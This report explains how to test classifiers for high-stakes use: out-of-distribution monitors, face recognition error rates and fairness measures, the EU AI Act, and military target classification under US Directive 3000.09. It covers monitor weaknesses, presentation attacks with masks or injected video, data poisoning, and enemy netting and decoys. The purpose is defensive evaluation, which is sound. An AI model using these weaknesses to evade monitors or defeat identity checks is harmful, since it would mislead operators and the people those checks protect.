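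Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on skin photographs and industrial parts. Most did worse when the unfamiliar object differed in colour from the region the network was trained to examine, even though a greater difference should be easier to detect. One popular method compares each image with its nearest neighbours in the training data. On metal nuts marked with ink, its AUROC was 71 percent when the ink was similar in colour to the region the network was trained to examine and 37 percent when it wasn't. With the dissimilar ink, the method tended to score marked nuts as more familiar than clean ones. On pills, the figures were 93 and 86 percent.

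Only 16 nuts had ink on them, so those figures are rough. On the skin photographs, which included thousands of marked images, detectors that used a network's internal features lost 7 points on average, while those that used its outputs lost 1.5. All these results may be optimistic, because they come from the best settings found for each detector. The feature-based detectors probably lost more because many of them give little weight to features that already vary a lot in the training data, and colour often affects those features. Training with randomly altered colours didn't reliably help.

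In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that better settings can't solve the problem, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped, and a detector based on those features had an AUROC of 54 percent. Detectors that look for uncertain outputs have a different weakness, since a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence and have low confidence on a familiar but ambiguous image. This suggests that the drone's detector could easily miss a new kind of farm machine that resembles a launcher.

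A detector can also flag so many images that an operator would soon learn to ignore it. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a detector set to flag about 1 percent of familiar radar images. It flagged 66 to 94 percent of 1,345 other vehicle images, depending on the network and the settings, although the networks classified those images very well on average.

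A buyer should ask how a monitor compares with one that raises alarms at random. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) found that two learned monitors were no better than random alarms at reducing hazards. Predicting the harmful error itself may work better. The monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) learns from examples in which an object detector overlooked a person, but a good detector produces few known misses to learn from. For now, a monitor can help choose images for auditing, but it shouldn't count as a reason to approve a network for untested conditions.

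### When the correct answer seldom arrives

An X-ray settles whether a disc was cracked, but investigators may be unable to reach the site of a vehicle strike safely, and the wreck may not show what the vehicle was carrying. Suppose they confirm that 30 of 50 strikes hit launchers and 2 hit harmless trucks, but can't determine what the other 18 hit. Counting only the settled cases gives an error rate of 6 percent. The true rate could be anywhere from 4 percent, if all 18 were launchers, to 40 percent, if none were. The report should give the whole range, because treating the unknown cases as correct would hide how high the error rate could be.

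Several steps can narrow it:

- Save the exact image, the score, the versions of the network and threshold, and the operator's decision for every vehicle, including those that nobody attacked.
- Have analysts identify a random sample of the recorded vehicles from longer footage or another sensor, without seeing the network's label. Two analysts should work separately.
- Fly regularly over vehicles of known type, placed in conditions like those of current missions.
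- Look for reports of civilian harm from outside the chain of command, and enter them in the assurance case as counter-evidence.

Testers can put vehicles in place more easily than they can make them realistic. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of military testing by a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. If too few answers arrive to support the original error limits, the approval should expire on a fixed date unless new evidence justifies renewing it. Until then, commanders can restrict the network to picking out vehicles for analysts who have time to check them.

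### What to retest after a change

Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies an unexpected risk. The amount of work depends on the change:

| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained network | Every score | All tests, searches and proofs, with fresh independent data, and the operator trial |
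| Compressed network | Scores near the threshold; speed | The full test on the final equipment, and any proofs |
| New camera | Every image | Data collection, then all tests on the new images |
| Changed threshold | Both error rates, in every group | The error rates from saved scores, and the operator trial |

A retrained network needs a new operator trial even if its error rates have improved, because operators may have learned to recognise the old network's mistakes and won't expect the new ones.

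In Paterson and colleagues' example, the team compresses the network to fit the car's small computer and then reruns its verification there. The team should compare the two versions image by image as well as by their totals. Both might miss 15 of 1,000 cracked discs, but if the compressed network misses six that the original caught, the engineers should find out what those six have in common.

Changing the camera can reduce a classifier's accuracy far more than the camera's specifications suggest. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) reports that networks trained on one collection of radar images and tested on another recognised almost no fishing vessels, whichever collection they were trained on. In one of the two directions, they also recognised almost no tankers. Methods for detecting the errors had AUROCs between 35 and 79 percent,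 too low for an operator to rely on them for a warning. Test results from the old camera are weak evidence of how the classifier will perform with the new one until the team has shown, on images from both, that the error rates agree.

A changed threshold takes the least work to check, since the team can recalculate both error rates in minutes if it has saved the scores. But if it tries many thresholds and keeps the best, it needs fresh images to confirm the result. It also has to ask users about the change. A short trial with a few police forces could have revealed their objections to the higher face-search threshold before British police chiefs ordered it nationally.

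## Standards and evidence for biometric identification

An airport gate compares a traveller's face with one passport photograph, while a search of the UK's Police National Database compares a face with about 19 million photographs. The same network may do both jobs, but an error rate that is excellent for the gate can be far too high for the search, because each comparison could produce a false match.

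The false match rate applies to a single comparison. It is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. The matching figure for a search is the false alarm rate, the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that return at least one candidate. If the false match rate is p, the gallery holds N people and the comparisons are independent, then

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

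With a false match rate of one in a million, this gives:

| People in the gallery | Searches with at least one false candidate | Average false candidates per search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 12 million | over 99.99% | 12 |

NIST compares search algorithms at a false alarm rate of 0.3 percent, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. In a gallery of 12 million, that requires a false match rate of about one in 4 billion. Testers could not confirm such a rate with independent pairs, because they would need about 24 billion different people. NIST instead measures the false alarm rate directly by running searches for people who aren't in the gallery.

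### Where real searches depart from the formula

Comparisons in the same search are not independent, because they all use the same photograph. Suppose that 1 percent of search photographs are so blurred that each falsely matches one person in 10,000, and that the other 99 percent never produce a false match. The average false match rate is then one in a million. If comparisons were independent, 63 percent of searches in a gallery of a million people would return a false candidate at this rate. Here only 1 percent do, and each of those returns about 100. An operator would much prefer this system, since a list of 100 lookalikes is an obvious sign of a bad photograph.

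The mix of people in the gallery also affects how often a search returns a false candidate. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives the example of hypothetical software searching a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never matches a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery then returns a false candidate about 18 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for a man, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

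Some search software doesn't make N separate comparisons. It may adjust each score based on the others, or arrange the gallery so that it examines only a few promising faces. With some of these designs, the false alarm rate hardly rises as the gallery grows. Nobody can use one-to-one results to predict how such software will perform in searches, so NIST advises testing searches separately.

### Technology, scenario and operational evaluation

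ISO/IEC 19795 is the main series of standards for measuring biometric performance. Part 1, revised in 2021, defines the error rates and distinguishes three kinds of evaluation:

| Evaluation | What testers do | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Run algorithms on stored images | Which algorithm makes fewer errors on the same images | Cameras, users and staff |
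| Scenario | Have volunteers use a complete system in a mock-up | How often people fail to get through, and why | Real users' behaviour and motives |
| Operational | Measure a system in actual use | How it works at that site with those people | Often the misses, because nobody knows who was there |

A technology evaluation starts after somebody has taken the photograph, and this can make a big difference. Suppose that the camera at the airport gate fails to capture 3 percent of travellers, and the software misses 0.5 percent of the rest. The gate turns away

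0.03 + 0.97 × 0.005 = 3.5 percent

of genuine travellers on a single attempt, seven times the software's own miss rate. Letting them try again will help some of them, but a traveller whom the camera can't capture because of their height will probably fail three times in a row.

Volunteers in a scenario test can reveal this. They are less useful for estimating how often people evade a system, since they have no reason to look away from the camera. Only an operational test includes the real crowd, but testers need an independent way to establish who was in the crowd.

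### Testing with fake faces and fingers

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers tests in which somebody tries to deceive the sensor, which the standard calls a presentation attack. The attacker might hold up a printed photograph, play a video on a phone, wear a silicone mask or press a moulded fingerprint onto a reader. Many systems include a detector for such fakes, and the standard measures its two errors separately:

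- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the detector accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as fake.

Testers report the share of fakes that the detector accepts separately for each kind of fake, because an average can hide a weakness. Suppose a laboratory tests ten kinds equally often, and the detector stops every fake of nine kinds but accepts half of the silicone masks. The average error rate is 5 percent, but an attacker who learns about the masks will fool the detector half the time.

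A fake that passes the detector must also match the intended victim, so the standard also has a measure for the complete system, the impostor attack presentation accept rate. If the detector accepts a mask 50 percent of the time, and the software matches it to the victim in 40 percent of those cases, the attack succeeds 20 percent of the time.

The standard sets no pass mark, so the buyer has to choose one. A stricter detector stops more fakes but also delays more honest people. At a gate with 10,000 travellers a day, a BPCER of 2 percent sends 200 of them to staff. The buyer should also ask how many masks the laboratory made, because 300 attempts with one mask mostly show how well the detector handles that mask. The results don't cover new kinds of fake, or an attacker who bypasses the camera and feeds a false video into the software.

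These tests matter most for gates, phones and other systems where an impostor wants to be matched to someone else. A wanted person walking past a police camera is trying to avoid a match, and may only need to wear a hat and look down.

### NIST's results in autumn 2026

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation is a continuing technology evaluation. Developers submit prototype algorithms, and NIST runs them on large collections of government photographs. Its one-to-one table lists 451 developers. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, by a company that competes in the evaluation, summarises the results as of 19 October 2026:

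| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best miss rate | Median miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa and border | 1 in 1 million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, heads at least 45° apart | 1 in 1 million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border and border | 1 in 1 million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
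| Border and unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best figure in each row may come from a different developer, so no single product necessarily achieves all of them.

The choice of algorithm matters most when photographs are poor. With mugshots, the median developer's algorithm misses about twice as many people as the best one. With border photographs, which officers take quickly with webcams and which average only 38 pixels between the eyes, it misses 17 times as many. A buyer who chose a supplier on its mugshot results could therefore get much worse results than expected at a border.

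Even the best software misses one person in 30 at a kiosk, although the threshold there is looser than the one used to compare border photographs. Nobody supervises the kiosk camera, and many of its pictures show tilted or partly cropped faces. The people at the kiosk were cooperating, unlike most people filmed by a shop's security camera.

Image quality is hard to reduce to one number, though. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that tests by NIST and others show a poor quality score does not always predict a failed match. A police force that automatically discards low-scoring photographs may therefore lose usable leads. It should first measure how its own software's error rates vary with the score.

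NIST's search results are also very good. In March, NEC (2026), a Japanese supplier, reported an error rate of 0.06 percent. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that it ranked first in every kind of mugshot search, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported cutting its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent since 2025, but it gave no error rates, so a buyer can't tell whether the improvement affects one search in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

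The top-ranked algorithm in NIST's face identification tests doesn't stay first for long. In February, an algorithm that QazSmartVision had submitted at the end of 2024 still had the lowest miss rate in several categories (Biometric Update, *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N*). By September, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American company, had climbed the search table (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*). The gaps between suppliers are also narrowing (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). If two suppliers miss 0.06 and 0.08 percent of people, they differ by one search in 5,000, and price or camera quality probably matters more.

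NIST now requires new participants in its search evaluation to meet a minimum accuracy in one-to-one comparison, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. This requirement is a condition for taking part and doesn't certify any system for police use.

### Differences between demographic groups

An algorithm with a low average error rate can still have error rates that differ greatly between groups. NIST tested one algorithm at a threshold meant to give a false match rate of 3 in 100,000. The actual rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

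NIST also measures these differences in searches, using a gallery of about 350,000 people and 858,000 search photographs. It groups people by sex and region of birth because it has no data on ethnicity. Its examples include a false alarm rate for East Asian women about 200 times the rate for East European women, and a rate for West African women about 19 times the East European women's rate. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

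Much of the difference between 200 and 19 comes from the gallery, which holds nearly nine times as many East Asian women as West African women. Dividing each false alarm rate by the number of women from the same region in the gallery gives a rough rate per comparison. By that measure, the rates for East Asian and West African women are both about 50 to 60 times the rate for East European women. A police force with a different gallery would get different false alarm rates from the same software.

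NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false match rates differ between groups even when image quality is good. One possible cause is too few faces from a group in the training data. Differences in misses depend much more on photography. For example, poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height may photograph very tall or short people at an awkward angle. Better lighting may therefore reduce misses, but uneven false match rates call for different software or a higher threshold. NIST recommends basing the threshold on the group with the most false matches, which will increase misses for everybody.

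ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, covers how to measure and report differences in error rates between groups. According to NIST, it requires two summary measures. The first is the highest group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates (the nth root of the product of n rates). The second is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all groups have the same rate.

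These measures can conflict with a plain ratio between the worst and best groups. Here are false matches per million comparisons for two invented algorithms:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Algorithm B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.3 |

The plain ratio favours B. The geometric mean and the Gini coefficient favour A, even though A gives no group a lower error rate than B does. The geometric mean can fail in small tests too, because if one group happens to have no errors, the mean is zero and the measure is undefined. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that research by Fime, a testing company, and academic partners also found that no single measure reliably assesses demographic bias. A buyer should ask for each group's error rate and the number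 of people it is based on.

Some developers have reduced the demographic differences since NIST first published on them in 2019, but the differences persisted in the latest one-to-one results, reported in September 2026 (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

### The software that British police use

In the National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test, the software behind the UK police database, at a threshold of 0.9, missed 8.1 percent of people who were in the gallery, over 100 times NEC's rate in NIST's test.

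The two tests used different photographs and thresholds, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Weaker software and a very strict threshold are more likely to explain it than poor images, since the laboratory used clear photographs. Whatever the cause, a police force can't use the leading algorithms' results as evidence for an algorithm it bought years ago.

The laboratory's gallery was also around a hundredth the size of the real one. Suppose that the software makes independent comparisons and that both galleries have the same mix of people. The false alarm rates at a threshold of 0.8 would then grow like this:

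| People searched for | 180,000 images (measured) | 19 million images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 99.7% |
| Black women | 9.9% | over 99.9% |

If the software's false alarm rate stays the same as the database grows, the measured figures would also apply to the full database. Because the possible values range from 9.9 percent to near certainty, the rate should be measured rather than inferred from theory. NIST suggests running large batches of searches offline on the operational system, which the police could do with photographs of volunteers who have never been in custody.

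The laboratory has also tested live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. In its *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), volunteers on the watchlist walked among the public past Metropolitan Police cameras. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89 percent of them. The laboratory estimated that false alerts would occur for about 1 in 6,000 passers-by with 10,000 people on the watchlist and 1 in 60,000 with 1,000 people, a tenfold difference that matches the formula.

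### One false match on the London railway

In a later trial, railway police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match. They spent £320,000 and made no arrests directly from facial recognition, according to Liang (2026) in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

One false match in 500,000 scans is a rate of two per million. If the scans were independent, the 95 percent confidence limits would be about 0.05 and 11 per million. The scans were probably not independent, since the same commuters pass the station repeatedly.

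At the laboratory's rate of 1 in 60,000, the police would have expected about eight false alerts. Better software, a shorter watchlist or a higher threshold may explain why they had fewer. The explanation matters because a higher threshold would also have made the system miss more wanted people, and the trial's false match count doesn't measure those misses.

To calculate a miss rate, the police would need to know how many people on the watchlist walked past the cameras. They can't infer this number from the absence of arrests. Perhaps no wanted person used the stations on those days, or several did and the cameras missed them all.

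The police could fix the problem cheaply by adding 200 volunteers to the watchlist and having each walk past the cameras once during an ordinary rush hour. If the system missed 20, the miss rate would be 10 percent, with confidence limits of about 6 and 15 percent. The volunteers should include people in hats and people looking at their phones, in roughly the proportions found in the crowd.

A low miss rate alone would not show that the trial was worth £320,000, because the trial's value also depends on how many wanted people pass the cameras and what the officers would otherwise have been doing.

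### Do better benchmarks answer the critics?

Face recognition has become much more accurate. NIST found in 2018 that 0.2 percent of searches failed to return the right person, compared with 4 percent in 2014 and 5 percent in 2010. The tests differ, so these figures are not exactly comparable with the latest ones, but typical software from ten years ago is a poor guide to what the best software can do now.

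Critics in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, object that NIST's benchmark images are "overly ideal compared to real world conditions". In its slides on demographic differences, NIST concedes that it doesn't hold images with every kind of degradation. It replies that the critics assume high error rates require poor images, whereas the large demographic differences in false matches appear even with good portraits. Poor images might increase or reduce those differences, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says nobody has fully worked out which.

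NIST's reply is convincing about false matches between groups, and if anything it strengthens the case for caution. It is less convincing on the objection about misses, which NIST agrees increase with poor photographs. NIST's earlier work on video shows how much harder such images can be. Many faces in video are small, unevenly lit or turned away, and NIST limited the galleries in that study to 48,000 images because of the lower quality, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report reveals the difficulties of identifying faces in video images*. Today's software would certainly do better, but the kiosk results suggest that poor images are still a problem.

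A more direct test would use photographs from closed police cases in which fingerprints or DNA had established who was in the picture. Testers could rerun those images against the full database and count the misses. To count false alarms, they could repeat the searches after removing the person's own photographs from the database. Solved cases may have clearer pictures than unsolved ones, so the results would still be somewhat optimistic. Cases that the police solved through face search should stay out of the sample, because the software has already succeeded on them.

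Other objections concern how organisations use the results. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission found that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and in 2023 the commission barred the company from using such systems for five years. A better algorithm would have produced fewer false matches, but it can't ensure that staff check an alert before they follow a customer round the shop, or prevent a wrongful arrest by an officer who treats a lead as proof.

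Some people object to police scanning everyone in a public place even if the software makes no mistakes. Higher accuracy doesn't resolve their objection, and may worry them more because it makes wider surveillance practical.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates remote biometric identification, which it defines as identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. This includes live cameras and searches with recorded images, but not passport gates that only confirm a traveller's claimed identity.

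The Act bans police from using live systems in public places except to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. A national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. In urgent cases, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

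Permitted live uses and searches with recorded images count as high-risk, which brings further duties:

- The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use.
- The test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used.
- The system must keep logs, and people must be able to oversee it and override its output.
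- Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The Act contains no numerical limit on errors, so "appropriate" accuracy depends on the intended use and on standards that support the law. A provider could accurately declare a miss rate measured on high-quality portraits, but that figure would be of little help to a police force that searches with doorbell footage. A buyer should check that the declared conditions match its own.

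The rule about two people also has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do the most harm. The rule doesn't apply to these uses if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. It does apply when a police force uses the same software to investigate crime. The Act doesn't bind British police, so neither the London trial nor the national database has to meet these requirements.

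The ban on live police use, with its exceptions, has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed to postpone them, as Biometric Update reported. For biometric identification, they now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a buyer who wants declared error rates or a second reviewer should write that requirement into the contract.

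## Standards and evidence for telling hostile from benign targets

Testers of a drone's classifier may never find out whether a truck in a test image was hostile, because the answer can depend on who was driving it and what they meant to do, whereas testers of face recognition can usually establish who is in a photograph. The crews of real launchers will also try to make the network fail, and they can change their methods after the tests have ended.

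### An enemy who adapts

Suppose that the network misses 5 percent of launchers in the open and 60 percent of those under camouflage netting. If a tenth of the launchers in the test have netting, the overall miss rate is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5 percent

Once the enemy notices that launchers under netting survive, it might cover 80 percent of its launchers. The miss rate would then rise to 49 percent, even though the network is unchanged. Testers should therefore report a separate miss rate for each method of hiding, and commanders should expect the most effective method to become common.

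Decoys increase false alarms. If the enemy puts 60 inflatable launchers among the 1,000 vehicles on the drone's route, and the network flags 70 percent of these decoys, the operator gets 42 alarms from decoys, about 20 from ordinary vehicles and 19 from real launchers. Fewer than a quarter of the alarms are correct.

Images of foreign equipment are scarce too. A team might have four captured launchers and photograph each one 500 times, in different places and weather. If the network recognised the launcher in all 2,000 photographs, and the trials were independent, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.15 percent. But photographs of one launcher share its paint, dents and any modifications. If the correlation ρ between errors on the same launcher is 0.3, the 2,000 photographs are equivalent to only about 13 independent ones, and the limit is about 20 percent. However many photographs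 the team takes, k launchers can't provide the equivalent of more than k/ρ independent ones, which is 13.3 here, so the team needs more launchers. Simulated images can add angles and weather, but the simulator's model of the launcher probably comes from the same four vehicles.

### From a shape on the screen to a lawful target

Before anyone fires, people have to settle several questions, and an image can answer only some of them:

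| Question | Possible answer | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: is anything there? | A vehicle on the road | The image |
| Recognition: what kind of thing is it? | A heavy truck | The image, with enough detail |
| Identification: which type is it? | A launcher on the attached list | The image, with more detail |
| Allegiance: whose is it? | The enemy's | Radio signals, or a track from its base |
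| Lawfulness: may this unit attack it now? | Yes, once the bus has passed | A commander's judgment |

In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army scientist, published measurements of how much detail people need to detect, recognise and identify a target. Observers had an even chance of detecting a vehicle when the sensor could separate one pair of black and white lines across the vehicle's narrowest side. They needed four pairs to recognise it and 6.4 to identify it. A pair of lines takes at least two pixels, so the three tasks need at least 2, 8 and about 13 pixels. Suppose a launcher is 3 metres across its narrowest side and each pixel of a drone's camera covers 10 centimetres at 1 kilometre. An observer would then have an even chance of detecting the launcher at 15 kilometres, recognising it at 3.8 and identifying it at 2.3.

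A network needs its own measurements, but it can't recover detail that the camera never recorded. If it must classify every vehicle as one of ten types, it will still output a type at 10 kilometres. The requirement should therefore allow the output "vehicle" when the image supports nothing more specific.

A target's appearance often doesn't show which side it belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, for example. If 70 percent of the tanks in an area are the enemy's and the two armies' tanks look alike, a network that labels all of them hostile will be right 70 percent of the time, but it will mislabel every friendly tank.

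Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also allows an attack on an object only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with that advantage, and nobody may attack surrendering soldiers. A launcher in use and one in an outdoor museum may look the same to the network. A pickup truck can become a lawful target when its passengers open fire, even though its shape stays the same.

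A network should report the type of vehicle and leave the judgement of whether it is hostile to people with other information. Training the network on the label "hostile" can do harm. If the analysts who labelled the images knew where each vehicle was, their labels partly reflect its location, and the network may learn to recognise the surroundings, such as a road, instead of the vehicle.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

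Several layers of US documents apply to such a classifier, with different force:

| Document | Force inside the department | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding policy | Design, testing and approval of weapons with autonomous functions |
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding procedures, with some approved exceptions | Operational and live-fire testing |
| Developmental test guidebooks | Advice | Testing during development |
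| Frameworks from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | Advice | Testing methods and responsible use |

Recent documents may use the name "Department of War" for the Department of Defense, a secondary name in use since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once somebody has activated them. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Testing of both kinds must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon:

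- works in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes practicable countermeasures
- finishes an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks the operator
- is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure.

The directive doesn't specify a sufficient level of confidence or an acceptable error rate. It lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the department's research priorities, which suggests they were still unsettled in 2023. Each program has to set its own limits, and two programs could both comply with the directive even if their limits differed by a factor of ten.

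An autonomous weapon normally needs two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. Three officials must approve it at each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

Weapons exempt from these reviews, though not from testing, include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base, a crewed ship or a deployed drone against missiles and other incoming equipment. The exemption could well cover a Patriot battery defending a base, the type of system that shot down the Tornado in 2003. It reflects how little time such a defence has to respond and doesn't imply that the risk is low.

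A modified weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the original approval. It is unclear when retraining a network changes it that much. The program could set testable criteria in advance, such as requiring a new review whenever the network is trained to recognize a new vehicle type or will be used in a new region.

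A larger gap is that the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. If an unarmed drone's neural network labels a truck as a launcher and a crew 50 kilometres away fires a missile at the coordinates, the directive may cover the missile but not the network that found the target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to the same difficulty, writing that AI already helps with steps before and after a weapon fires and that autonomy may in future lie in a network of connected platforms.

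### "Appropriate" judgment and the rewrite of 2026

The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't formally define "appropriate". According to Tan, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. Vagueness is reasonable in a policy that covers everything from ship defences to drones, but a tester can't pass or fail a system against such wording. The test plan has to replace it with measures such as the minimum time per label and the share of wrong labels that operators accept.

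"Specific target group" is another uncertain term. Tan gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 40 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 560 square kilometres, which may also contain other tanks, perhaps friendly ones. The commander judged one formation, but the classifier now has to find its members in a population that may be much larger and more varied than any it was tested on.

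On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that requires the Pentagon to update the directive. The memorandum also orders the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the previous administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The update was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A test team should check which version is in force before writing its plan, because all the duties above come from the 2023 text.

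In February and March, before the memorandum, the Pentagon took action against Anthropic, an AI supplier that refused to remove contract limits on using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the memorandum as urging closer work with AI companies as long as they comply with the Pentagon's demands. Contract terms on permitted uses do not show whether a model works in those uses.

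### What Manual 5000.101 and the guidebooks add

Besides setting rules for test datasets, the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) turns the directive's general duties into procedures for operational testing. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, because test methods for it are the most mature. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until test methods for them improve.

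The manual covers the drone's classifier. It would probably not apply if a contractor replaced the classifier with a newer, general model that describes the scene in words and then names the vehicles, even though the operator would use the labels in the same way. The team could still follow the manual voluntarily, because its questions about misses, false alarms and operators apply to any system that labels vehicles.

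One provision of the manual tells testers to account for chance in training, because two runs on the same images can produce different networks. Suppose that five runs give miss rates of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9 percent, and the contractor delivers the network that missed 3 percent. The next retrained version will probably have a higher miss rate, even if the contractor does nothing wrong. Testers should ask for the results of all five runs.

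The manual also tells testers to seek contract terms that give them access to the developer's data, training settings and trained weights. They must evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, interpret its decisions, and react when it behaves unexpectedly. Live-fire testing must include attacks on the AI itself, among them data poisoning (tampering with the data used to develop or test the network) and evasion (disguising an input to cause an error).

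Under the manual, once a network is released, testers support automatic alerts, shutdown mechanisms and a way to return to an earlier version. The program manager must decide in advance what will trigger new tests. The manual sets no limit on misses or false alarms. The director of operational testing can approve exceptions for programs the director's office oversees.

The department's guidebooks cover earlier tests, including searches for worst-case errors. The CDAO, which leads the department's work on AI, has published frameworks for testing the model alone, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and the complete system in operation. It also offers a toolkit for Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The toolkit is advisory, but the manual refers testers to it, which gives it more influence.

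### One classifier through three rounds of tests

Suppose the drone carries missiles, and its network must miss no more than 5 percent of launchers and flag no more than 0.1 percent of other vehicles. If the drone will attack only vehicles that an operator has selected, the project needs no senior review. If the drone will select targets itself, senior officials must approve the project before the contractor starts formal development.

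The contractor trains the network, tests it on held-out images, and then hands over a model card and a data card. The model card describes the network's abilities and limits, and the data card describes where the images came from and who labelled them.

Government developmental testers install the network on the drone's own processor and fly it over real launchers and full-size replicas. Operational testers then give it to ordinary crews, with an opposing team that uses netting and decoys. Assuming that the trials are independent, the network's results might be:

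| Test | Launchers missed | Other vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 20 of 1,000 | 8 of 10,000 |
| Developmental, first version | 12 of 300 | 30 of 10,000 |
| Developmental, retrained version | 8 of 300 | 4 of 10,000 |
| Operational, launchers in the open | 2 of 40 | 1 of 2,000 |
| Operational, launchers under netting | 9 of 20 | – |

The false alarm rate in the first developmental test is 0.3 percent, although the contractor's own figures look good. Most of the false alarms come from a make of tractor that the contractor's images didn't include. The contractor adds pictures of this tractor and retrains the network, and the testers fly over new vehicles. The upper 95 percent confidence limits are now about 4.8 percent for misses and 0.09 percent for false alarms, so the network meets both requirements in these conditions.

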